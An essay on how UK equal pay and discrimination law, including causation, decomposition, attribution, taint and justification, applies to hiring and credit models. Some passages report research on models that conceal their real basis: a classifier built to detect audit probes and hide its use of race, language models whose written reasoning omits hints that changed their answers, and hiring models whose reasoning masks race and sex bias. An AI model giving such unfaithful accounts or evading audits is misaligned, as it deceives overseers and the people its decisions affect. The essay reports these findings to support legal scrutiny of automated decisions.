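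In *Scottish Water v Lynne Edgar* (2024), the original tribunal rejected the employer's defence because it could not tell which of two people had made the pay decision. On appeal, Lord Fairley held in the Employment Appeal Tribunal that the original tribunal had asked the wrong question. A tribunal must decide objectively what caused the difference in pay, and a manager's thoughts are only part of the evidence. The employer can prove the cause by circumstantial evidence, or through a witness who knows at second hand which factors mattered. Sometimes the difference does not come from a pay decision at all, as in the earlier case *Skills Development Scotland v Buchanan*, where it arose when staff transferred from another employer.

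Lord Fairley also held that the tribunal should have considered how well the two officers performed after the man arrived. Their later work was evidence of the skills they already had when Scottish Water set the man's salary, and of why the pay difference continued. He left a new tribunal to decide whether the defence succeeded.

Pickard (2024), in *Deploying a material factor defence in equal pay complaints*, accepts the result but doubts that cause can be wholly objective. If a manager knew nothing about a man's experience when setting his pay, it is hard to see how that experience could have produced the salary. Pickard also wonders whether Reid's reasons could count as Thomson's if he had rubber-stamped her proposal.

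The same problem arises whenever a recruiter approves a shortlist drawn up by software. If the law required proof of what the recruiter had in mind, the employer could rarely explain the list, because the recruiter usually does not know how the model scored anyone. *Edgar* suggests an easier route, in which the employer proves that the score determined who was on the list and then proves what produced the score. The employer would still need a witness who knows how the system works. The BBC's witnesses were guessing, so their evidence would probably have failed even under *Edgar*.

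### Reasons that explain only part of a difference

Dr Pamela Enderby, a senior speech therapist in the National Health Service, claimed in 1986 that she earned £10,106 a year while a pharmacist at an equivalent level earned £14,106. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the job market had played some part in the difference and that this was enough to justify all of it. The Court of Justice (1993) in Luxembourg, whose rulings then bound British courts, held instead that if a court can work out exactly how much of a difference is due to market forces, the employer has justified only that much. If the court cannot work this out, it must judge whether market forces were important enough to justify part or all of the difference. For example, if a shortage of pharmacists had accounted for £1,500 of the £4,000 difference, Enderby would still have had a claim to the other £2,500.

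*Enderby* was about justification, but the same arithmetic applies to causation. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, the original tribunal in *Perkins* accepted this, but it had no figure to apply. An automated decision system leaves a record of every applicant and result, which makes a figure much easier to calculate.

### Dividing a disparity between groups

Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose model selects 30% of men and 20% of women, gives unbroken work history as its reason for the difference. Its records show the following.

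| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an unbroken history | 600 | 400 |
| Selected from that group | 240 (40%) | 140 (35%) |
| Applicants without one | 400 | 600 |
| Selected from that group | 60 (15%) | 60 (10%) |
| All selected | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) |

Work history clearly has something to do with the disparity, since more men have an unbroken one and people who have one do better. But women also do worse than men with the same kind of history. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which two economists published separately in 1973, measures the two effects:

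M − W = (x_M − x_W) × b_M + [(a_M − a_W) + x_W × (b_M − b_W)]

M and W are the selection rates of men and women, as before. For each sex, x is the share of applicants with an unbroken history, a is the selection rate without one, and b is how many percentage points an unbroken history adds. In the example:

10 = (0.60 − 0.40) × 25 + [(15 − 10) + 0.40 × (25 − 25)] = 5 + 5

The first five points are the explained part, which comes from the difference in work histories. The five points in square brackets are the unexplained part, which remains after accounting for the company's factor. Each part amounts to 50 interviews per 1,000 women. Every additional feature adds a term to the formula, and a statistical regression estimates the values of a and b.

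Statistically, the remainder shows only that something other than work history is involved. It could be bias or a legitimate factor that the company forgot to mention. In a pay claim, the employer bears the burden of proof, so it has to pay any part of the difference it cannot account for. Under the same rule, the company in the example would be answerable for five of the ten points.

However, interviews are harder to divide than money. The company has rejected 800 women, and the calculation does not show which 50 would otherwise have had an interview. Without looking at individual applications, a court could say only that each woman had lost, on average, a one-in-sixteen chance of an interview.

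How much of the gap in selection rates work history explains can depend on whether the formula uses the men's or the women's rates. In the example it doesn't, because an unbroken history adds 25 points for both sexes. But suppose the model selected 26% of the women with an unbroken history and 16% of those without. The women's overall rate would still be 20%, but an unbroken history would add only 10 points for them. The difference in work histories would then explain 0.20 × 25 = 5 points at the men's rates and 0.20 × 10 = 2 points at the women's. The company would presumably quote the 5 points and a claimant the 2.

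Changing the reference group can even reverse the sign of the answer. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hospital records of men and women in intensive care, measuring how much of the difference in their death rates was explained by their condition on admission in 139 subsets of the data. With ordinary linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of the explained or unexplained part in 27 subsets, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. In one group of patients, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this with women as the reference group and minus 0.7 with men, although the second figure was not clearly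 different from zero.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both calculations. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) instead proposes averaging the two results, which would give 3.5 points in the altered example. Quintero and colleagues object that averaging hides the conflict when the results have opposite signs.

Equal pay law offers a reason to prefer the men's rates. The equality clause gives a woman her comparator's terms, which suggests asking how she would have fared if the employer had treated her as it treated him. The analogy is weaker if the company can offer only 500 interviews. At the men's rates, 250 women would get interviews, so some men would have to lose theirs.

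The company can also make the remainder disappear by adding features to its list. A model that does not use sex as an input gives the same score to any man and woman whose other details are identical, so a decomposition that includes every feature will explain all ten points, however unfair the model is. That result proves only that the company applied the same formula to everyone, and it is no more informative than BMC's nine entries for merit. To give a useful explanation, the company would need to identify the features that produced most of the disparity and state what each one measures. Whether those features themselves reflect sex is a separate question.

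A factor can explain a disparity statistically without causing it. People with unbroken work histories may also have more experience or more recent references, which may be why the model selects them more often. Suppose the company changed only the work history entry and found that selection rates moved by 10 points instead of 25. The entry itself would then account for 0.20 × 10 = 2 points of the disparity, and the other three points credited to work history would come from features correlated with it. The question in *Edgar* is what caused the difference, so the company should have to run this test before attributing all five points to work history.

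### Attributing one person's score to features

A rejected applicant will want to know about her own result as well as the group's. Feature attribution divides a single score among the features used to calculate it. One of the best-known methods uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them.

Suppose a model selects anyone who scores at least 50. A man scores 60 and a woman scores 40. Their applications differ only in that she has a break in her work history and lacks a certificate that he has. To divide the 20 points between these two differences, an analyst reruns the model on his application with her details substituted. The score is 50 with only her work history substituted, 56 with only her lack of a certificate, and 40 with both.

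| Order of substitution | Effect of work history | Effect of certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Work history first | −10 (60 to 50) | −10 (50 to 40) |
| Certificate first | −16 (56 to 40) | −4 (60 to 56) |
| Average, the Shapley value | −13 | −7 |

The order matters because the model penalises the two together more heavily than it penalises them separately. Averaging over both orders removes that dependence, and the two averages add up to the full 20 points. For n features, the formula is:

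φ_j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here φ_j is the value for feature j, S is a set of other features that the analyst has already substituted, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score after those substitutions. The sum runs over every such set. Ten features can be substituted in 3,628,800 orders, so tools usually rely on approximations or shortcuts.

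Many tools compare an applicant with the average of a group. For a legal test, a better starting point would be to compare the applicant with a specific person who succeeded, just as an equal pay claim compares the claimant with a specific colleague.

The values in the table are correct, but they do not by themselves explain why she was rejected. Work history accounts for 13 of the 20 points, yet her break alone would not have led to rejection, because an application with her history and his certificate scores 50 and passes. Her lack of a certificate would not have been enough on its own either, so correcting either one would have got her an interview. A company that told her she had lost mainly because of the break would be misleading her.

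The attribution also does not show why a break should lower a score. The model may have learned the penalty from recruiters who disliked breaks or from records showing that people with breaks left sooner, and the scores would be the same either way. BMC had to explain what it meant by merit and how it had assessed it. A company relying on this feature should likewise have to explain how long a gap must be to count as a break and why it collected the information.

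Substitution can also produce implausible people, such as a 23-year-old with 20 years' experience. When comparing groups, the analyst must also decide how to pair their members. Koh shows that the pairing cannot be determined from the data alone, and proposes choosing the one that changes people's details as little as possible. The pairing does not affect the total attributed to all the features, but it can change how much is attributed to each.

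### When explanations disagree or mislead

Shapley values are one of several ways of attributing a model's output to its features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on data that included credit and criminal justice records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, and sometimes on whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. Most of the data scientists interviewed for the paper had run into such differences at work. An employer that can choose among methods after seeing the results can pick the most convenient explanation.

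It could also build a model that defeats the method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone. LIME and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, are two widely used attribution methods that alter records and observe how the output changes. The altered records tend to look different from real ones, so the researchers trained a second program to recognise them and switch to a rule that ignored race. The explanations then mostly pointed to an irrelevant feature, while the system still used race to make predictions about real people.

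Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which makes their explanations more persuasive but not necessarily more accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions and added hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the experiment shows why an employer cannot accept such reasoning without checking it.

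In a 2025 hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, models produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points between candidates of different races or sexes. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played any part, so a tribunal that read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

An explanation that an employer requests after the decision deserves even less weight. A language model asked in March why it rejected someone in January normally retains nothing from that decision. It generates a new explanation from whatever information it receives, much as the BBC's witnesses offered plausible reasons for fees they had not set.

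### Running the decision again

A company that has kept its model and its applicants' files can change one entry, rerun the model and see whether the result changes, whereas the BBC could not find out what it would have paid a less famous presenter in 2008. This test is much better evidence of cause than an employer in a pay claim can usually offer, and it does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty about their motives. It should carry more weight than an attribution or a written explanation, both of which the company can check the same way.

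The rerun must use the same version of the model, the same threshold and, for a language model, the same instructions as the original decision. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run with the feature and one without may not be enough. If the company selects a fixed number of people, it has to rank all the applicants again, because raising one person's score may push someone else off the list. The company must also change everything that reveals the feature. Deleting an entry for career breaks will achieve little if the dates of each job are still in the input.

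Karvonen and Marks identified the models' internal signals for race and sex and suppressed them while the models assessed candidates. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. This is strong evidence that those signals had produced most of the bias, even though the written reasoning had not mentioned race or sex. However, this method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial system seldom has.

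Rerunning a model cannot show why a feature should matter, because the model's weights, the numbers it has learned from past cases, determine only how each feature affects the score. Under *Edgar*, the employer may still be able to prove cause, because a factor can produce a difference without anyone having it in mind. The particulars that *BMC* requires would have to come from the people who chose the target, decided which features to include or set the threshold.

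Later evidence can help with part of that task. If recruits with unbroken work histories did the job better, the employer could argue that the feature had measured a real skill, much as Scottish Water wanted to rely on its new recruit's later performance. This evidence would be incomplete, since the employer sees only how the people it hired perform. Only a test of the model could establish whether it had used the feature.

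## Testing whether the reason is itself tainted

Suppose the company has run that test and shown that its model marked people down for career breaks. The company has proved a cause, but that cause may itself disadvantage women. If it does, it is a tainted factor, and section 69 of the Equality Act 2010 recognises two forms of taint.

A directly tainted factor treats the woman less favourably because of her sex, as when an employer pays a man more on the assumption that he has a family to support. An employer can justify a tainted factor only if the taint is indirect, meaning that the factor applies to everyone but puts women at a particular disadvantage, as a bonus for unbroken service might.

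### Disadvantage that nobody can explain

In most cases of indirect discrimination, the claimant can point to a barrier, such as a minimum height that fewer women than men can meet. Dr Enderby, however, could show only that speech therapists, almost all of them women, earned much less than pharmacists, most of them men, for work of equal value. The Court of Justice held that the employer must justify a significant pay difference between two such groups even if nobody has identified a barrier. The statistics must still cover enough people and must not reflect chance or temporary circumstances, as the Court of Appeal explained in *McNeil*.

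The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) concerned a general skills test that Home Office staff had to pass before promotion to certain grades. Consultants found in 2010 that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate (impact ratios of 0.40 and 0.37). Each disparity had a one in a thousand likelihood of arising by chance, but nobody knew the reason for either.

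Forty-nine people brought claims. The Court of Appeal held that they had to show why the test disadvantaged their group and that each of them had failed it for that reason. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale pointed out that no version of the legislation had required an explanation. Women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, for reasons that have no accepted explanation, but requiring a high chess grade for a job would still put women at a disadvantage. The employment tribunal in *Perkins* overlooked the rule that claimants need not explain why the disadvantage exists.

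The Home Office objected that people who had failed the test for unrelated reasons could benefit from other people's claims. Lady Hale's main answer was that an employer may prove that a particular claimant did not prepare, turned up late or left the test unfinished, in which case the test did not cause that person's disadvantage.

The court heard *Essop* together with the claim of Mr Naeem, an imam who worked as a prison chaplain. The Prison Service began putting Muslim chaplains on salaries only in 2002, and when Naeem joined the salaried staff in 2004, it took 17 years to reach the top of the pay scale. In April 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. Here the reason for the gap was known, because the Muslim chaplains had shorter service. The Court of Appeal thought this was not enough to show indirect discrimination, since people who aren't Muslim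 can also have late start dates. Lady Hale replied that some men also do most of the childcare, yet childcare can still be why a rule disadvantages women. She said the reason need not be unlawful or within the employer's control. Naeem still lost, because the original tribunal had found the pay scale justified while the Prison Service moved to a shorter one.

### What the rule means for an unexplained model

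Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, argues that using an algorithm easily counts as a "provision, criterion or practice" under section 19. If so, a rejected woman who can prove that the company's model selects 30% of men and 20% of women has shown group disadvantage, and the company must justify using the model. She does not have to show which feature is responsible or how the model combines features, and it makes no difference if the company's engineers cannot explain this either.

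This is probably the most useful part of UK law for someone facing an opaque system. The skills test in *Essop* was much like a model with millions of weights, in that pass rates visibly differed between groups but nobody could say why. Not understanding its own system doesn't help the company at this stage, and it may hurt the company later, when it has to defend that system.

She must still prove that the disadvantage comes from the model, so she needs selection rates for the people it assessed, which the company holds. In *McNeil*, the Court of Appeal read the European cases as also requiring a "considerable" difference between the proportions of each group who suffer the disadvantage, although the disadvantage itself can be slight. The company can also respond that the model did not cause her own rejection, for example because she lacked a driving licence the job required and the software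 removed her before scoring began.

The evidence she needs also depends on what she challenges. If she challenges only the penalty for career breaks, she has to show that this feature put women at a disadvantage, which requires the arithmetic from the last section. If she challenges the use of the whole model, the overall rates are enough.

### Controls that hide the disparity

An analyst comparing men's and women's results usually holds some features, called controls, constant so as to compare like with like. Omitting a relevant control can make a fair process look biased. The opposite error, included-variable bias, occurs when a control itself reflects the disadvantage under investigation, which can make a biased process look fair.

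The Employment Appeal Tribunal did something similar in Naeem's case. It left out every chaplain employed before 2002, and the disadvantage disappeared, because a Christian and a Muslim who started on the same day with the same appraisals earned the same. But the complaint was about the effect of start dates, so the tribunal had held constant the factor in dispute. The Supreme Court put the earlier chaplains back into the comparison. Lady Hale adopted an earlier judge's warning that the pool should not "incorporate the disputed condition", and held that in general it should contain everyone whom the practice affects.

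Work history raises the same problem in the running example. The decomposition attributed five points of the ten-point gap in selection rates to work history and left five unexplained. The explained five points arise because the model favours an unbroken work history, which 60% of the men but only 40% of the women have. That is a group disadvantage in the sense of section 69(2). A company that reported only the unexplained five points as the real disparity, on the ground that this figure compares men and women with similar careers, would leave that disadvantage out. The decomposition helps the employer prove what caused the gap, but the claimant can also use it as evidence of indirect taint.

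Under the pay rules, the company would have to justify the five explained points, and it would lose on the other five because it had not accounted for them. If the work history entry produced only two of the explained points, as in the rerun described earlier, the company would have to name the features behind the other three before anyone could test those features for taint.

After *Naeem*, a claimant does not need to explain at this stage why the women took breaks, and is safer not doing so. Lady Hale cited earlier equal pay cases in which length of service disadvantaged women because they had taken breaks to look after children. The claimants in *McNeil* began by assuming that the same explanation applied to them, but had to drop it because HMRC's figures did not support it for their grades.

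Whether an analyst should control for a factor depends on the question. The analyst has to hold work history constant when testing for direct discrimination, meaning whether a model treats a man and a woman with identical careers differently. The analyst must let work history vary when testing whether rewarding an unbroken history disadvantages women.

Controlling for a factor can also hide an entire disparity. Suppose the company says its model relies on ratings from applicants' previous managers, and its records show the following.

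| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom managers rated strong | 500 | 250 |
| Selected from that group | 250 (50%) | 125 (50%) |
| Other applicants | 500 | 750 |
| Selected from that group | 50 (10%) | 75 (10%) |
| All selected | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) |

Men and women with the same rating do equally well, so the ratings explain all ten points. If the managers rated people accurately, that is a good answer. If they gave women lower ratings for the same work, the company has only shown that the discrimination happened before the applications arrived. Market rates can be tainted in the same way, and the claims against the retailer Next raised this issue.

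Telling these two situations apart requires a measure from outside the company's own data. Suppose a panel marks the applicants' work without seeing names and finds 500 strong men and 350 strong women. A strong rating is worth 40 points in the table, so the real difference in quality accounts for (0.50 − 0.35) × 40 = 6 points of the gap. The managers' underrating of women accounts for (0.35 − 0.25) × 40 = 4 points. This calculation assumes that the model would treat corrected ratings as it treats the present ones, and that the panel does not share the managers' prejudices. Neither assumption is certain, but the four-point estimate is still more useful to a court than a regression that finds nothing.

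### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

The discussion so far has followed the usual view of biased algorithms, which treats a model's features as neutral on their face and any taint as indirect. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that this view defines direct discrimination too narrowly, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. In those cases, the company would generally have no opportunity to justify its model.

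*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes two routes to a finding of direct discrimination in European Union law, which it calls inherent and subjective discrimination. Inherent discrimination concerns the criterion itself. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule did not mention sex, but the House of Lords held that it discriminated directly because the pension age itself depended on sex.

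It is not entirely clear how exact the match has to be. British courts have also treated pregnancy as an exact proxy for sex because everyone who loses out is a woman, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. A model that marked down graduates of a women's college would fit that pattern, since it would harm only women, even if most women were unaffected. In *Essop*, Lady Hale suggested a match in the other direction, saying that the case would have been closer to direct discrimination if every minority candidate had failed the skills test.

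The other route is to examine how the decision was made. A manager whose unconscious bias affects a decision discriminates directly, even without malice. If a model trained on that manager's decisions reproduces the bias, it would be odd if the employer's legal position improved merely because software now applies it. The experiment by Karvonen and Marks gives this argument some support, since suppressing the models' internal signals for race and sex removed most of the bias. Race and sex were fairly literal causes of those models' decisions, even though no rule mentioned them.

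By contrast, Campbell and Smith (2022) propose a general theory in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* under which direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a reason for doing so. Software does not regard anything as a reason in the ordinary sense, and a manager who relies on a score may not know that it reflects sex. Biased models would then mostly fall under indirect discrimination. However, the theory is hard to reconcile with *James*, since the council could have chosen pension age without considering sex.

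In practice, few features match a protected characteristic exactly. In the running example, 400 men have a career break and 400 women do not, so the penalty for breaks falls on both sexes and any taint is indirect. A model can combine dozens of weak clues to guess someone's sex almost perfectly, but courts have spoken of "exact correspondence", and nobody knows whether a nearly perfect match would be enough. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* cautiously concludes from the European cases that the doctrine could cover proxies in recruitment software, provided that people can detect and understand them. Where they cannot, a claimant might still be able to show that the protected characteristic determined the result.

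Well-meant adjustments have no defence either. If a company raised women's scores to offset a bias in its training data, a man who lost his place could claim that it had treated him less favourably because of his sex. Deleting sex from the data is not a safe alternative, because proxies for it remain. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, caution that the ban on using gender in credit decisions does not necessarily benefit women.

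The argument seems strongest for features that only one sex can have, and for models whose output changes when only the name is changed. It is much weaker for features such as career breaks, where ordinary indirect discrimination law already works well and lets the company justify using them.

### Legitimate targets and features

Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, have tried to turn these legal distinctions into a test that a model's builder could apply. They start from the premise that a disparity may reflect a real difference between people or an error in the model, and that the law treats these two cases differently.

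The test begins with the target, the outcome the model predicts, which must serve a legitimate aim that meets a real need. A lender may predict repayment, for instance, because it cannot stay in business without recovering its loans.

They then sort the features by whether each would belong in the true process that produces the outcome. Income and existing debts belong in a model of loan default, but hair length does not. Hair length may correlate with default because it correlates with sex, but it has no plausible effect on repayment and would add nothing to a model that already had the right information. The answer depends on the setting. A postcode is a legitimate feature in pricing flood insurance because it indicates nearby rivers and slopes, but in a university application it is probably a proxy for race or social class.

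The last part of the test concerns the model's errors. For each person, the estimation error is the model's predicted probability minus the true one:

ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true)

Here y is the outcome, x is what the model knows about the person, and x_true is everything that really bears on the outcome. Conditional estimation parity holds when

E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

where E is an average, x_p is the protected characteristic and x_l stands for the legitimate features. In words, among people whose legitimate features are the same, the model's average error should not depend on their sex or race. The absolute difference between the two sides, which Sargeant and Magnusson write as ω, is the quantity to minimise.

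Suppose a lender looks at equal numbers of men and women with the same income, debts and type of job.

| | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of default | 10% | 6% | |
| Model A's prediction | 8% | 8% | Equal predictions, unequal errors |
| Model A's error | −2 points | +2 points | ω = 2 points |
| Model B's prediction | 10% | 6% | Unequal predictions, equal errors |
| Model B's error | 0 | 0 | ω = 0 |

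Model A passes the more familiar test of treating similar people alike, which is the same as parity among similarly qualified people. It fails conditional estimation parity because it overstates the risk of lending to women. Model B estimates that risk accurately for both women and men.

However, Model B can separate these men from these women only by using their sex or a proxy for it. If the lender refused a man because of the two extra points, that would be direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that the law forbids this even where the difference between the groups is real. They say insurers barred from using sex must look for information closer to the actual risk. If the lender finds such information, such as a record of missed bills, it can correct Model A lawfully. Until then, the law on direct discrimination may require the lender to use a model that fails Sargeant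 and Magnusson's test.

The larger problem is the second term in the definition of error, the true model, which Sargeant and Magnusson say nobody ever observes. It is theoretical in their framework, and they suggest that a court can act as a kind of oracle by reasoning about what a sound decision would have been based on.

Data can fill some of the gap. A lender cannot observe one borrower's true chance of default, but it can see what share of a group defaulted. If the model predicted an 8% default rate for a large group of similar women and 6% of them defaulted, it overestimated their risk by about two percentage points on average. This method works only if the lender records defaults accurately, and it leaves out rejected applicants, whom the model may have misjudged most.

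Data cannot show which features are legitimate, because a feature may belong in the true process as a result of past or present unfairness. If recruits with career breaks leave sooner because the company makes life hard for parents, breaks really do predict departures, and an accurate model would include them. On the reasoning in *Naeem*, they would still be indirectly tainted. Passing the test is therefore some evidence that a feature is justified, but it is not evidence that justification is unnecessary.

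### The Finnish credit decision

No reported UK judgment concerns a comparable system, so Sargeant and Magnusson apply their framework to a case from Finland, whose discrimination law is similar. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that in July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. When he asked why, the company first said that it did not have to give reasons, then that it had relied on a statistical credit score.

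He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. The score came from an outside provider, whose system awarded points based on how common bad credit records were in each group he belonged to. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the matter to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against the company. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives the date of the ruling as 21 March 2018.

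The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim and that making a profit from credit is a legitimate business, but it rejected the way the company had used each of the four features.

| Feature | Effect on the applicant | The tribunal's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Being relatively young counted against him | Not legitimate here, though it might be in assessing young people with little credit history |
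| First language | As a Finnish speaker he got fewer points than a Swedish speaker | In practice it separated people on ethnic lines, with no compelling justification |
| Place of residence | Living in a sparsely populated area counted against him | The company had no evidence that an area's general data proved anything about one resident's ability to repay |
| Gender | As a man he got fewer points than a woman | European Union law prohibits gender as an actuarial factor in financial services, whatever the statistics show |

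He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable if the company continued it. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never brought one.

*Algorithms in credit scoring*, by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. The tribunal still considered whether the company's methods were proportionate. A British court would not consider proportionality for gender, because using gender this way would be direct discrimination with no defence. Residence is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, so a claimant would have to show that using it disadvantaged a protected group, such as people of a particular ethnic origin.

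The tribunal's treatment of residence resembles the burden of proof in a pay claim, because the company offered a factor, could not show that it was related to repayment, and lost the point. The tribunal then went further than it needed to, saying that assessing creditworthiness means looking at the individual's own income, assets and credit behaviour, and that a lender may not decide solely by extending other people's behaviour to the applicant. Every statistical model does this, including one that uses income, but income differs from residence because it describes the applicant's own means of repaying.

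The decision also shows how heavily conditional estimation parity depends on the oracle. Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that the system violated this parity because it still ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently after allowing for legitimate features, and the tribunal had held that there should be no legitimate difference between them. The true model is therefore a legal finding, since nobody measured it. Gender is a clearer example, because the tribunal excluded it even though men did default more often, which was why the provider gave them fewer points.

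### Targets that carry the bias

A model with well-chosen features can still be tainted if the outcome it predicts is a poor substitute for the one that matters. A company that wants good employees may have to settle for predicting promotion, and a lender that wants to know about future borrowers has records only of past ones. Sargeant and Magnusson measure the mismatch for each person as the distance between two probabilities:

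γ = ‖p(ỹ | x_true) − p(y | x_true)‖

Here y is the outcome that matters and ỹ is the recorded outcome. They say that if the average of γ among people with the same legitimate features depends on sex or race, ỹ is an inappropriate substitute for y and might be discriminatory.

The formula can miss bias because it measures the size of the substitute's error but not its direction. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a group would do well in a job, but recruiters approve 55% of the men and 45% of the women. The substitute is wrong by five points for each sex, so γ is the same for both and the condition is met, even though a model trained on recruiters' approval would learn a ten-point preference for men. Keeping the plus and minus signs of the errors would reveal this preference.

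*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model used in American health care to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help. Sargeant and Magnusson cite it to show the importance of choosing the right outcome. The model predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the model underestimated their need. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal scores.

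The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an audit that only compared its predictions with actual costs. The researchers found the bias only because they also had medical records, which gave them a separate measure of how ill people were.

Hiring data rarely includes anything so independent. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model trained on people who had succeeded at a company and used to score applicants for suitability. It favours slow speech, active verbs and certain sports. Its high scorers go on to earn good reviews and quick promotions. But if the managers who decide those reviews and promotions prefer men, these results show only that the model can predict whom those managers will favour.

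The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues that a company need not explain why such features matter, because the legal test is whether the selection method works. Kelly-Lyth accepts that this may reflect the existing cases but says the legislation does not require it, and that courts could require a company to explain why each feature is appropriate to the aim. Her position fits the pay cases better, because BMC could not rely on merit without saying what it had measured. Predicting who will be promoted raises the same question about what managers measure when they decide promotions.

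## Justifying a factor that disadvantages one group

An employer whose pay factor disadvantages women can still win by proving that relying on it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The same test applies in hiring, credit and public services.

### The proportionality test

The test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case about a German department store that kept part-time workers, most of them women, out of its pension scheme. The store wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers generally refused to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The European Court of Justice held that the exclusion had to meet a real need of the business and be both suitable and necessary for meeting it. In *Elias* (2006), Lord Justice Mummery turned this into three questions for British courts: whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a basic right, whether the measure is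 rationally connected to the aim, and whether the measure goes no further than necessary.

In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), the UK Supreme Court added a balancing exercise. Mr Homer joined a police legal database at 51, when exceptional experience could make up for not having a law degree. His employer later had trouble recruiting and introduced a better-paid grade that required a law degree. By then he was 62 and due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years. Lady Hale held that the requirement disadvantaged people of his age, and she sent the question of justification back to the employment tribunal. The tribunal had to weigh the effect on that group against the importance of the aim to the employer. Wanting graduates might well be legitimate, but the employer also had to show that withholding the grade from people in his position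 was reasonably necessary.

Lady Hale also said that any remedy must be neutral. When new rosters for London Underground drivers disadvantaged women because they were more likely than men to be single parents, the remedy was to make arrangements for single parents of either sex. Homer's employer could likewise have made arrangements for everyone it had appointed before it introduced the degree requirement.

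A measure can be "reasonably necessary" even if the employer had other options. In *Hardys & Hansons Plc v Lax* (2005), a pub company argued for more leeway than this in the Court of Appeal. Lisa Lax, who recruited the company's pub managers and tenants, had asked to share her job when she returned from maternity leave. The company refused, and one of its witnesses called the problems "insurmountable" and said that job sharers would have to be telepathic to work together. The employment tribunal thought these objections were exaggerated, because the sharers could have kept most of what they needed to know on a database.

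In *Hardys and Hansons Plc v Lax*, the company argued that a tribunal should ask only whether the refusal fell within a range of reasonable responses, the lenient test used for unfair dismissal. Lord Justice Pill held that employers have no such margin of discretion. The tribunal must take account of the reasonable needs of the business, but it "has to make its own judgment" (quoted in Barnett, 2005, *Justification of Indirect Discrimination*). A more serious effect on the disadvantaged group requires a stronger justification.

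Tribunals must therefore consider the alternatives. The judges in *Lax* quoted an earlier case, *Allonby*, in which a college had dismissed part-time teachers to save £13,000 a year. The tribunal had accepted the college's reasons, but the Court of Appeal sent the case back. The tribunal had not asked whether the college could have stopped its departments from overspending or made a similar saving without dismissing anyone, and it had not weighed the college's need against the harm to women.

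### Saving money as an aim

An employer can almost always save money by continuing to pay a disadvantaged group less, so a defence based on cost alone would defeat most claims. The European Court of Justice rejected that defence in 1998. Clarkslegal's *new ruling lends helping hand to employers balancing budgets* explains that the extra expense of treating both groups equally is not a justification on its own.

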